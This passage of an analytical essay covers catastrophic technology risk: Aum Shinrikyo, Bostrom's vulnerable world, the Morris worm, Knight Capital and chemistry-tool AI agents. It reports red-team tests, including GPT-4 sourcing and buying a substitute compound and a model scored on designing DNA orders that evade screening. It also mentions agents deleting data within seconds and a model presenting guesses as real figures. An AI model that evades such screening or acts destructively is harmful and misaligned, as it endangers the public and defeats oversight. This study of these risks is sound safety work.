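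Myhrvold's account of Aum shows how much an estimate of potential deaths depends on whether a group can use the materials it has. He cites experts who estimated that the cult had the ingredients for enough sarin to kill millions, and he thinks better dispersal in Tokyo would have killed far more people. He is probably right about Tokyo, but killing millions would have required a working plant, a reliable way of spreading the gas, and enough time to make and release it before the police arrived. The cult had none of these in March 1995. He also writes that Aum produced botulinum toxin and anthrax, but the later interviews suggest that it probably never had a dangerous form of either.

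Cheryl Rofer, a scientist who writes about weapons of mass destruction, argues in *I Hope the Government Doesn't Listen to Nathan Myhrvold* that he also misunderstands what a threat is, since the definition includes intent. Forecasts that focus on available technology have a poor record. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that after Aum, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No such attack occurred in that time. Myhrvold wrote in 2013 that an optimist might expect another decade to pass before terrorists set off a nuclear bomb in an American city, and more than a decade has now passed without one.

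### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been as easy to make as a dynamite bomb. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines different physics, in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

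In this story the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers the easy method and wants to keep it secret. To persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, the students it expels will wonder why, and some will work it out. Banning the materials is not much more promising, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Before long, extortionists, fanatics and people who just want to see what happens are destroying cities. Bostrom concludes that people avoided this outcome because bombs happened to be hard to make, and that they cannot count on the same luck with every invention.

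Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The world would have to change what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

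He also explains how ease of use and destructive power trade off. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could release a germ that killed billions, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years, because a single success would be enough. Dynamite was very easy to use but did limited harm each time. Sarin could in principle have killed far more people, but a rich organisation with its own chemical plant used it with only modest effect.

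### The arithmetic of spread

Bostrom relies on large numbers of people to make disaster likely. If a randomly chosen person has even a tiny chance of wanting to destroy a city, then someone in a big enough crowd will want to. Suppose that N people hold a weapon and each has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that one particular holder causes none is 1 − p. If the holders act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so:

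chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at one in a million, the results are:

| Holders (N) | Average disasters a year (N × p) | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

While the risk is low, ten times as many holders means almost ten times the risk. Once at least one disaster is nearly certain, adding holders barely raises the probability, but it still raises the expected number of disasters. Adding years has the same effect as adding holders, so 1,000 holders over a century carry the same 9.5% risk as 100,000 holders in one year.

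The risk from a weapon that could destroy a city depends heavily on p, the chance that any one holder uses it in a given year, and nobody has measured p. If p is one in a hundred million, a million holders bring the yearly risk to only about 1%.

The formula also assumes that holders act independently, but bombers often copied one another. Copying adds attacks, as in Hammes's feedback loop between bombings and recruitment, and Bostrom expects that after a first nuclear attack, the idea would be on everyone's mind. If p is the chance that someone acts without an example to follow, copying doesn't change the chance of a first disaster but increases the number that follow. If each disaster inspires an average of 0.5 more, the expected total doubles.

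Belonging to an organised group has a different effect. Suppose the million holders are split into 1,000 sects of 1,000 people, and each sect acts together or not at all, with a one-in-a-million chance of acting. Each member's p is the same as before, but the chance of any disaster in a year drops from 63% to 0.1%. The expected number of disasters is still one a year, because a sect that acts causes a thousand. The worst case may therefore be very bad even when the yearly risk is low.

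Even if p varies from person to person, the overall risk depends almost entirely on the average p, as long as holders act independently. But that average may change as the weapon spreads. If the first 1,000 holders are carefully vetted soldiers, later holders will probably be more dangerous and the formula will understate the effect of spread. If the first holders sought the weapon in order to kill, the formula will overstate it. Suppose 1,000 such people each have a p of one in ten thousand, and the 999,000 who follow them each have a p of one in ten million. The yearly risk is 9.5% with the first 1,000 alone and 18% with all million holders, so multiplying the number of holders by a thousand does not quite double the risk.

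A holder's p can also change over time, because it depends on both the will to cause a disaster and the skill to succeed. Aum had a strong will to kill for years before it had a weapon that worked. Practice can raise the chance of success, while arrests, accidents and the loss of a production plant can lower it.

### Objections to the vulnerable world

In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that he had never seen a data series showing small groups doing more damage over time with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or hacking. This is a strong objection to Myhrvold, who claims that the cost of lethality has already collapsed. Cronin's figures do not refute it, because they measure how widely bombings spread, not whether each attacker was killing more people. The objection is weaker against Bostrom, who makes no claim about a past trend.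 A single invention could create his easy nukes without any warning in the earlier data. But this also means that no past record can count strongly against his hypothesis.

Hanson also worries that designing policies around extreme and very unlikely cases will make them bad policies. The measures Bostrom considers would be severe, since he thinks a general ability to cope with such inventions would require far more preventive policing and global governance than exist now. Deborah Avant, reviewing Cronin's book in a roundtable, similarly argues that Cronin too readily assumes state power is the best protection against violence. Governments also misuse new technology, and a state strong enough to watch every potential bomber could itself do great harm.

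Narrower controls are easier to defend. Bostrom suggests that governments could limit DNA-making machines to a few closely monitored companies that produce DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy one. Scientists would still get their DNA, but far fewer people would have the machines, which reduces N in the formula. Avant warns that qualities such as low cost and ease of use attract attackers to a technology but also make it valuable to everyone else, and that policymakers often lack the technical knowledge to restrict one use without impeding the other. European governments had some success with dynamite. Bombings declined under regulation, and builders continued to use it to blast rock.

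## The Morris worm and Knight Capital: programs that did damage faster than people could react

A computer program can repeat an action thousands or millions of times after one person starts it, whereas someone had to carry and set off each dynamite bomb. In 1988 a student's program disrupted much of the early internet overnight, and in 2012 a fault in a brokerage firm's software cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Neither the student nor the firm appears to have wanted the damage.

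### A program that copied itself

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. A worm is a program that runs on its own and copies itself from one machine to another. At the time, the internet linked about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities, government laboratories and military sites.

Morris wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeals court ruling that upheld his conviction. He designed the worm to spread widely while using little computing time and attracting no attention. Tom's Hardware's *On this day in 1988 the Morris worm slithered out* repeats the FBI's account that he wanted to gauge the size of the internet instead. Bringing machines to a halt would have served neither purpose.

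Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist who helped fight the worm at Purdue University, thought nobody could be sure of the motive. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) found no instructions in the code to damage anything, although the worm's author clearly had the skill to include some. He also found no way to halt the worm once it was running.

The worm entered machines by exploiting flaws in common network software, guessing passwords, and using arrangements that let a user of one computer log in to another without a password. It could infect only two families of computer, but those were common in research. Each new copy looked for more machines to infect, so Morris only had to start the program once.

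### Why the copying rate mattered

Several copies of the worm on one machine would slow the machine down and reveal the worm, so Morris had each new copy check whether another was already there. Because he worried that programmers would protect their machines by faking a "yes", he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven.

If other copies try to enter an infected machine n times, this rule leaves about n/7 extra copies running. Morris expected few attempts and knew that people typically shut their computers down every week or two, which would clear the worm. Seven attempts between shutdowns would leave one extra copy running, which users might never notice.

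The real number of attempts was far higher. Spafford's chronology includes a machine at the University of Chicago that logged more than 225 attempts in seven and a half hours. If all of them had reached the check, about 32 extra copies would have stayed. At the University of Utah, the average number of processes waiting to run on one machine reached 100. Fewer than 10 was normal for such a machine outside working hours. Princeton's main computer crashed.

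Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overload, but the check had other faults. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that copies arriving within a few seconds of each other could fail to detect one another. The check was also more likely to fail on a slow machine, so as copies built up and slowed a machine down, more of them stayed. A one-in-seventy rule would have helped, but it might not have made the worm harmless.

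### The response

The worm started at about 5 p.m. Eastern time. Sites began reporting it at about 9 p.m., and by early morning it had infected many machines across the country. Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, sent out a first repair shortly before 6 a.m. They had worked fast, studying an unknown program in the middle of the night, but by then the worm had been spreading for about 13 hours.

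Morris saw that the worm was copying itself much faster than he had expected and phoned a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. with instructions for stopping it. The warning took more than a day to get through because the machines and network were overloaded. Many administrators had also shut down their email or disconnected from the internet. Disconnecting kept the worm out, but it also kept out news of the repairs. Eichin and Rochlis point out that shutting down email alone was worse, because the worm had other ways in.

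Most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening, two days after its release. Experts across the country used the same network that had spread the worm to exchange copies of it and publish repairs, and Spafford argued against restricting communication in response.

### How many machines it infected

Most accounts say that the worm infected 6,000 computers. The figure is 10% of 60,000 machines, and the 10% is little more than a guess. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, traces the guess to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT. That percentage was then reportedly applied to the whole internet.

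The programmer Paul Graham, who later founded a company with Morris, says he was there when the figure was "cooked up". He writes in *The Submarine* (2005) that someone guessed both the size of the internet and the share infected. He adds that nobody can now find the true number, because people removed the worm by restarting their computers, which erased the evidence.

Infection rates varied widely between sites, so MIT was a poor guide to the others. At the research institute SRI, between a third and a half of the more than 120 machines in one centre had the worm, while the machines it attacked at the University of Pennsylvania were all immune. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet estimated the total at 1,000 to 3,000. Spafford wrote that the worm affected less than 5% of machines, which also means fewer than 3,000. These estimates are probably more accurate than 6,000,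 though they are also rough.

The cost is even less certain. The same Harvard researcher estimated it at between $100,000 and $10 million, mostly in lost staff and computer time. The worm destroyed no files, but experts told the GAO that a slightly altered version could have erased them or changed them unnoticed for weeks.

### The conviction and the first emergency team

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which had never been tested on a program of this kind. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

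On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause a loss. The Second Circuit disagreed, ruling that under the law at the time, the government had to prove only that he intended to enter the computers without authorisation. Someone who deliberately broke in could be guilty even if a programming mistake caused all the damage.

Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authority, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and was allowed to send mail to other machines on the network. The court replied that he had used a flaw in the mail software to enter, without permission, computers where he had no account, rather than using the software to send mail.

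When the worm spread, no organisation was responsible for security across the internet, and administrators who found it didn't know whom to tell. After another break-in later that month, the Pentagon's research agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to emergencies on the agency's networks.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

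Knight Capital was an American stockbroker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what went wrong at the firm on 1 August 2012. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

The fault was in a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of SMARS without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

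In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the last one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

The first signs of trouble were automatic emails that one of Knight's systems began sending staff at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened. The emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", and 97 went out before the opening. Knight had not designed them as alerts, its staff generally did not review them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

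When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges because it no longer counted what it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused Power Peg to start running there too.

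In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought roughly $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so the errors also changed the prices other investors got.

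Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press article *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). The rival trading firm Getco helped rescue Knight and merged with it the year after the glitch.

### Calculating the damage

When a program repeats a harmful action at a steady rate, the damage is:

damage = harm per action × actions per second × seconds until someone stops it

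Knight lost $460 million on 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. SMARS made roughly 1,480 trades per second, with an average loss of $115 each.

A person making the same mistake by hand would have done far less damage. At one trade every ten seconds, a trader would have made 270 bad trades in 45 minutes and lost about $31,000.

The formula also gives a rough idea of what different safeguards would have saved:

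| Safeguard | Trades per second | Seconds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 1,480 | 2,700 | $460 million |
| Someone disconnects SMARS after 5 minutes | 1,480 | 300 | $51 million |
| Someone disconnects SMARS after 1 minute | 1,480 | 60 | $10 million |
| The software allows at most 10 trades per second | 10 | 2,700 | $3 million |
| The software stops trading at a $2 million position | 1,480 | 0.8 | $0.14 million |

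The last row uses the $2 million limit that Knight had set for the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. Nothing in the software enforced that limit. Knight's unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together, or about $2.5 million per second. At that rate, an automatic stop at the limit would have acted in under a second.

These figures are based on the assumption that the loss grew at a constant rate, which it probably did not. The failed repair presumably made the trading faster, and large positions tend to be more expensive to unwind than small ones. Both would have made the losses smaller in the early minutes than in the later ones, so a quick stop might have saved even more than the table shows.

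A cap of ten trades per second would probably also have blocked a great deal of legitimate business, because SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares. A more precise check would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. If a customer wants 500 shares, such a check can block the purchase of a 501st without slowing anyone else's trades. The SEC found that Knight had no such check.

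The formula needs a change for the Morris worm, because each new copy could make more copies. If the worm had spread from one machine to 3,000 in ten hours at a steady doubling rate, it would have doubled about every 52 minutes. Stopping it after five hours would have left only about 55 infected machines, whereas stopping Knight's trading halfway through would have halved the loss. The worm's real spread was less regular and must have slowed as it ran out of vulnerable machines, but acting early still prevents much more of the harm when a program multiplies.

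### The market access rule

Knight's lack of automatic limits cost it money and was also illegal. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, covers brokers that connect directly to exchanges. They must have controls that block orders before they reach the market if the orders would exceed preset financial limits or appear to be errors or duplicates.

Knight relied instead on a screen that displayed its positions after the trades happened. The screen gave no automatic warnings and did not show the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the unwanted shares building up as soon as the market opened, but could not quickly find the source.

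Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, advises other brokers to study the case and lists controls, including one that halts a system when it starts behaving abnormally. Such a control matters because a written limit could not stop a trade, and the rule had already been in force for a year when Knight's software failed.

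### What the tools supplied

Morris's worm copied itself across the network, and each copy could attack more machines. When it guessed a user's password, it could also use that password to open the user's accounts on other machines. A person with Morris's knowledge could have broken into computers one at a time, but would have reached far fewer in a night.

Direct market access let Knight's software place trades quickly and commit the firm's money without anyone's approval. Each completed trade left Knight with a position that it had to pay to get out of. The same connection had served Knight's customers for years, so market access alone did not cause the loss, which also required the old code, the missed server and the lack of an automatic limit.

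Neither program needed intelligence to cause this damage. Power Peg followed a simple instruction and no longer had the step that made it stop. Morris needed considerable skill to write the worm, but the worm only followed his rules. A more capable program might even have done less damage, for example by detecting that a customer's order was already complete.

The damage didn't require malice either. The worm would have spread in the same way whatever Morris intended, though his intent is less clear than Knight's. He broke into other people's computers on purpose and made the worm hard to remove. Spafford thought he might have meant to clog the internet, and noted that Cornell's investigators had found comments in his code that hinted at worse. But Morris also tried to limit the copying and to send out a warning, which suggests he didn't mean to cause such harm.

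In both cases, people noticed the problem early enough to prevent most of the harm but could not act in time. AI agents have since deleted data within seconds, which leaves even less time to step in. A person watching a screen is therefore a weak safeguard, so the software that carries out an agent's actions has to limit them.

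## Language models connected to chemistry tools

A chemist has to decide what to make, obtain the ingredients and do the laboratory work. A language model without tools can only give written advice. In 2023 several groups connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to literature searches, molecule databases, suppliers' catalogues and laboratory robots, so that it could also take part in obtaining ingredients and doing the laboratory work.

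### GPT-4 and a chemical catalogue

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. In one test, a red teamer, an outside expert who looks for ways to misuse a system, gave the model a set of chemistry tools and asked it to find compounds similar to a given one, propose substitutes sold in a commercial catalogue, and buy one. One tool searched and summarised scientific papers, another looked up molecules, and others checked the catalogue and suggested chemical changes that would produce a compound available to buy.

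In an example published by OpenAI, GPT-4 used chemistry tools to find substitutes for a leukaemia drug that were for sale. Without the tools, it could have named a similar compound from memory, but it could not have checked whether anyone sold it. OpenAI warned that the same steps could find alternatives to a dangerous compound.

The purchase went less smoothly because the supplier wanted a university or laboratory address, but the package still reached the red teamer's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier knew the buyer was a genuine researcher or whether its delivery checks were lax. One order is little evidence about suppliers in general, but a better model would not have changed this supplier's rules.

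### Coscientist

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) described Coscientist, an AI agent that could plan and run experiments. GPT-4 did the planning and had four commands, which let it search the web, run Python code, read equipment manuals and send instructions to laboratory machines. The Python code ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that protected the user's computer from unexpected actions.

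To measure what web search added, Boiko and colleagues asked several models how to make seven common compounds and scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 as the lowest acceptable score. Every model without search got ibuprofen wrong. GPT-4 with search reached an acceptable score for ibuprofen and got full marks in every trial for four other compounds, including aspirin. It did worse than some of the models without search on two very common compounds, perhaps because their training data covered those compounds well. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring was subjective.

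The manuals gave the agent knowledge that GPT-4 could not have had. In the main experiment, the agent had to carry out two standard reactions for joining carbon atoms, using a heating and shaking device that went on sale after GPT-4's training data ended. It looked up the reactions online, chose ingredients from a prepared plate, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for a robot that moves liquids. The program failed at first because it used the wrong command for the new device. The agent consulted the manual and corrected the program, which then ran. Chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction.

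People had stocked the plate with suitable ingredients, so the agent never had to obtain anything. They also moved plates by hand, but made none of the decisions during the experiment.

Boiko and colleagues also connected the agent to Emerald Cloud Lab, a company whose equipment customers can operate remotely. The agent wrote working instructions for analysing a caffeine sample, but the machine injected an air bubble along with the sample. A chemist standing beside the machine might have noticed the bubble. The researchers concluded that remote laboratories need automatic quality checks.

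An early version of the work tested the agent for misuse with 11 requests for controlled drugs and chemical weapons. The agent offered a synthesis for four and refused seven, five of them after looking up the substance online. Web search therefore helped the agent recognise some dangerous requests, although the same tool could also find instructions. The researchers said they would fully release their code, data and prompts only after the United States regulated such uses of AI.

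### ChemCrow

Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) built ChemCrow, a similar agent with a wider range of chemistry software. They gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools, including web and literature search and programs that predict the properties of molecules and reactions. The agent alternated between reasoning and tool calls, as in Yao and colleagues' ReAct.

The researchers tested the agent on 14 tasks, such as planning how to make a compound and finding molecules that work in similar ways. The published version of the paper, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, reports that the agent planned how to make an insect repellent and three catalysts, which a robotic laboratory connected to the internet then produced. The agent also guided chemists to a new chromophore, the part of a molecule that gives it colour.

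Chemists and a language model both graded answers from the agent and from GPT-4 alone. The automated grader failed to distinguish clearly wrong GPT-4 answers from the agent's better ones. Someone without chemical training might also fail to, which matters because Bran and colleagues hoped the agent would make chemistry easier for non-experts.

Some of ChemCrow's tools were safeguards that checked whether a requested compound was a known chemical weapon or an explosive, and the software could stop the task if it found a match. Similar checks exist in newer products such as Edison Scientific's *Molecules*, a chemistry agent that can screen compounds for toxicity and against lists of controlled substances. Someone who builds their own agent can leave these checks out.

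### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

These demonstrations involved skilled chemists who set up the equipment and could judge the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether models help people without that training. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

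The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet along with the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Participants received no laboratory instructions and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

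The trial's three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

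Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, which fell just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among participants who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

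The models performed worst on DNA assembly, often producing wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. A novice may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them, which is hard to convey in text.

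Growing cells was also easier than the researchers had expected. More than half of the internet group succeeded without a teacher, although the task requires the kind of hands-on skill that Aum Shinrikyo's chief biologist lacked. A novice with unlimited attempts in a well-equipped laboratory may learn some of what an experienced colleague would otherwise teach. But a secret group would have to pay for each failure and risk discovery while it practised.

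Hong and colleagues did not test whether anyone could set up a laboratory, buy the materials or combine the tasks into a single project. The models could advise participants but not operate the equipment. The researchers warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do, or the effect of connecting models to tools that automate laboratory work. They give the example of Biomni Lab, a newer system specialised in biology that makes far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences and writing laboratory instructions. Errors of these kinds held participants back in the DNA task. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

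### How Anthropic rates its newer models

Language models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025. Anthropic rates its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, defined in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

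In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). In November Anthropic decided that the more powerful Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

People who meet the description in CB-1 are much like the participants in the trial, who were mostly undergraduates and mostly studied science or engineering, so the rating seems inconsistent with Hong and colleagues' result. But Anthropic relies on a different kind of evidence, largely written plans and test questions. Mythos 5.1, for example, scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, on which human experts averaged 0.22. The models in the trial had also done well on biology questions, and their users still struggled with the lab work, so high scores cannot establish that a novice with Mythos 5.1 would succeed. Anthropic admits that it is hard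 to be sure whether a model has reached CB-1, and it applies the rating as a precaution. That is reasonable, since the trial used much weaker models and could not rule out a large benefit even from those.

Anthropic also asked specialists to work with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Nobody rated it comparable to a world-leading expert. The model made scaling errors of tenfold or more and presented guesses as real figures. Users who knew enough to challenge it were more likely to catch these errors, while others carried them into their plans. Hong and colleagues had suspected the same weakness among their novices.

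In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2, participants had 16 hours to write research reports. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days in the Opus 5.5 exercise. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents, quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but calls such assessments "ultimately a function of vibes" and doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

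Anthropic has also changed the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated definition for new weapons among recent changes to the company's safety policy. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of an earlier model's system card, Mowshowitz objects that the old definition covered any significant help to people developing such weapons, while the new one covers only help that replaces scarce experts. He is right that the new threshold is harder to reach, since a model could greatly speed up a competent team without reaching it. Anthropic acknowledged something close to this in *Claude Fable 5*, its system card for an earlier pair of models. It judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

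Anthropic therefore limits what most people can do with its strongest models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different permissions, as the company explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, whose biology safeguards are looser.

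Trained scientists can be a threat too. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). They would presumably be less hindered than the novices in the trial, who lacked hands-on skills.

### Why better planning may not be enough

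Aum's failures suggested that a laboratory project can stall at any of several steps. If a project needs a sound plan, the right materials and competent laboratory work, its chance of success is:

chance of success = P(plan) × P(materials) × P(laboratory work)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The figures below are invented, for a novice who wants to make an ordinary legal compound:

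| Situation | Plan | Materials | Laboratory work | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| A model that plans perfectly | 100% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| A robot that works perfectly | 20% | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| Both | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Both, with a strict supplier | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |

Perfect planning adds 4 percentage points when the novice does the laboratory work, but 40 points when a robot does it. A model that makes little difference to a novice at the bench could therefore make a large difference to someone with an automated laboratory. This is the main reason not to apply the trial's result to agents that control equipment. It also means a strict supplier can cancel most of the benefit of the other tools.

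Most studies that use language models to design catalysts are still demonstrations, with narrow tasks, carefully chosen tools and heavy human supervision, according to *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2026 review. The software has become easier to obtain. Boiko and colleagues had to build their own system for searching the web and running code, but the product described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) includes both. Laboratory equipment still costs money, takes up space and needs people to stock and maintain it. Renting a remote laboratory avoids much of this, but the company that runs it can inspect and refuse orders.

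The calculation treats the supplier's check as unaffected by the model, which may be too optimistic for DNA. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, and a model might help a customer disguise an order. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on this with ten viruses and five criteria. The model met all five criteria for only one virus. It got full marks on the two criteria for making the fragments and evading the screening, and lost marks on whether the fragments would assemble and function as intended.

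On that evidence, the difficulty of designing working DNA limited the model more than the screening did. However, Anthropic plans to drop the test because its automatic scoring can pass designs that would not work and fail some that might. DNA companies can also check who is ordering, as the chemical supplier tried to do in OpenAI's 2023 test. A customer with a disguised sequence would still have to pass that check, though a stolen or forged identity might be enough.

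## What tools AI agents now hold

The chemistry agents of 2023 used tools that researchers had built or chosen for them. Developers can now download tools for most widely used software, usually as part of an MCP server. Many developers publish these servers openly, so researchers can count the tools and sort them by what they let an agent do.

### Two ways of sorting tools

In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and about 140 experts discussed how to classify agents' tools. NIST published two classifications that August in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*.

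AI agents have tools for perception, reasoning and action. Perception tools let a model observe things through databases, search engines or a machine's sensors. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, simulations and memory stores, help it work things out or remember them. Action tools let it change things directly, for example by running code, logging in to an account, posting on social media, making a phone call or moving a robotic arm.

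The other classification combines what a tool permits with where the agent uses it. NIST gives a typical system for each combination:

| Environment | Read only | Limited write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Looking things up in a set of documents | Using one application | A coding agent working on trusted code |
| Untrusted | Deep research | Using a web browser | Using a whole computer |

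Familiar products fit into this table fairly easily. ChatGPT's deep research feature reads the open web and writes a report, so it has read-only access to an untrusted environment. Comet, Perplexity's browser, has an agent that can book flights. The agent has limited write access in an untrusted environment, because it can only do what each website allows. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has write access in a trusted environment when it works on a firm's own code. If the user also lets it read web pages, the environment is no longer trusted, so a product's place in the table depends on its settings.

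### How Stein counted the tools

Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, sorted the tools by NIST's three purposes. The study covers servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, servers with no GitHub stars, and entries that did not clearly describe any tools left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

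Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, labelled each tool's purpose and the kind of work it supports. It also labelled each server as narrow-purpose, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency, or general-purpose, such as one that controls a web browser. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing the model's labels. Their labels matched the model's 81% of the time on purpose, 78% on the kind of work and 72% on generality.

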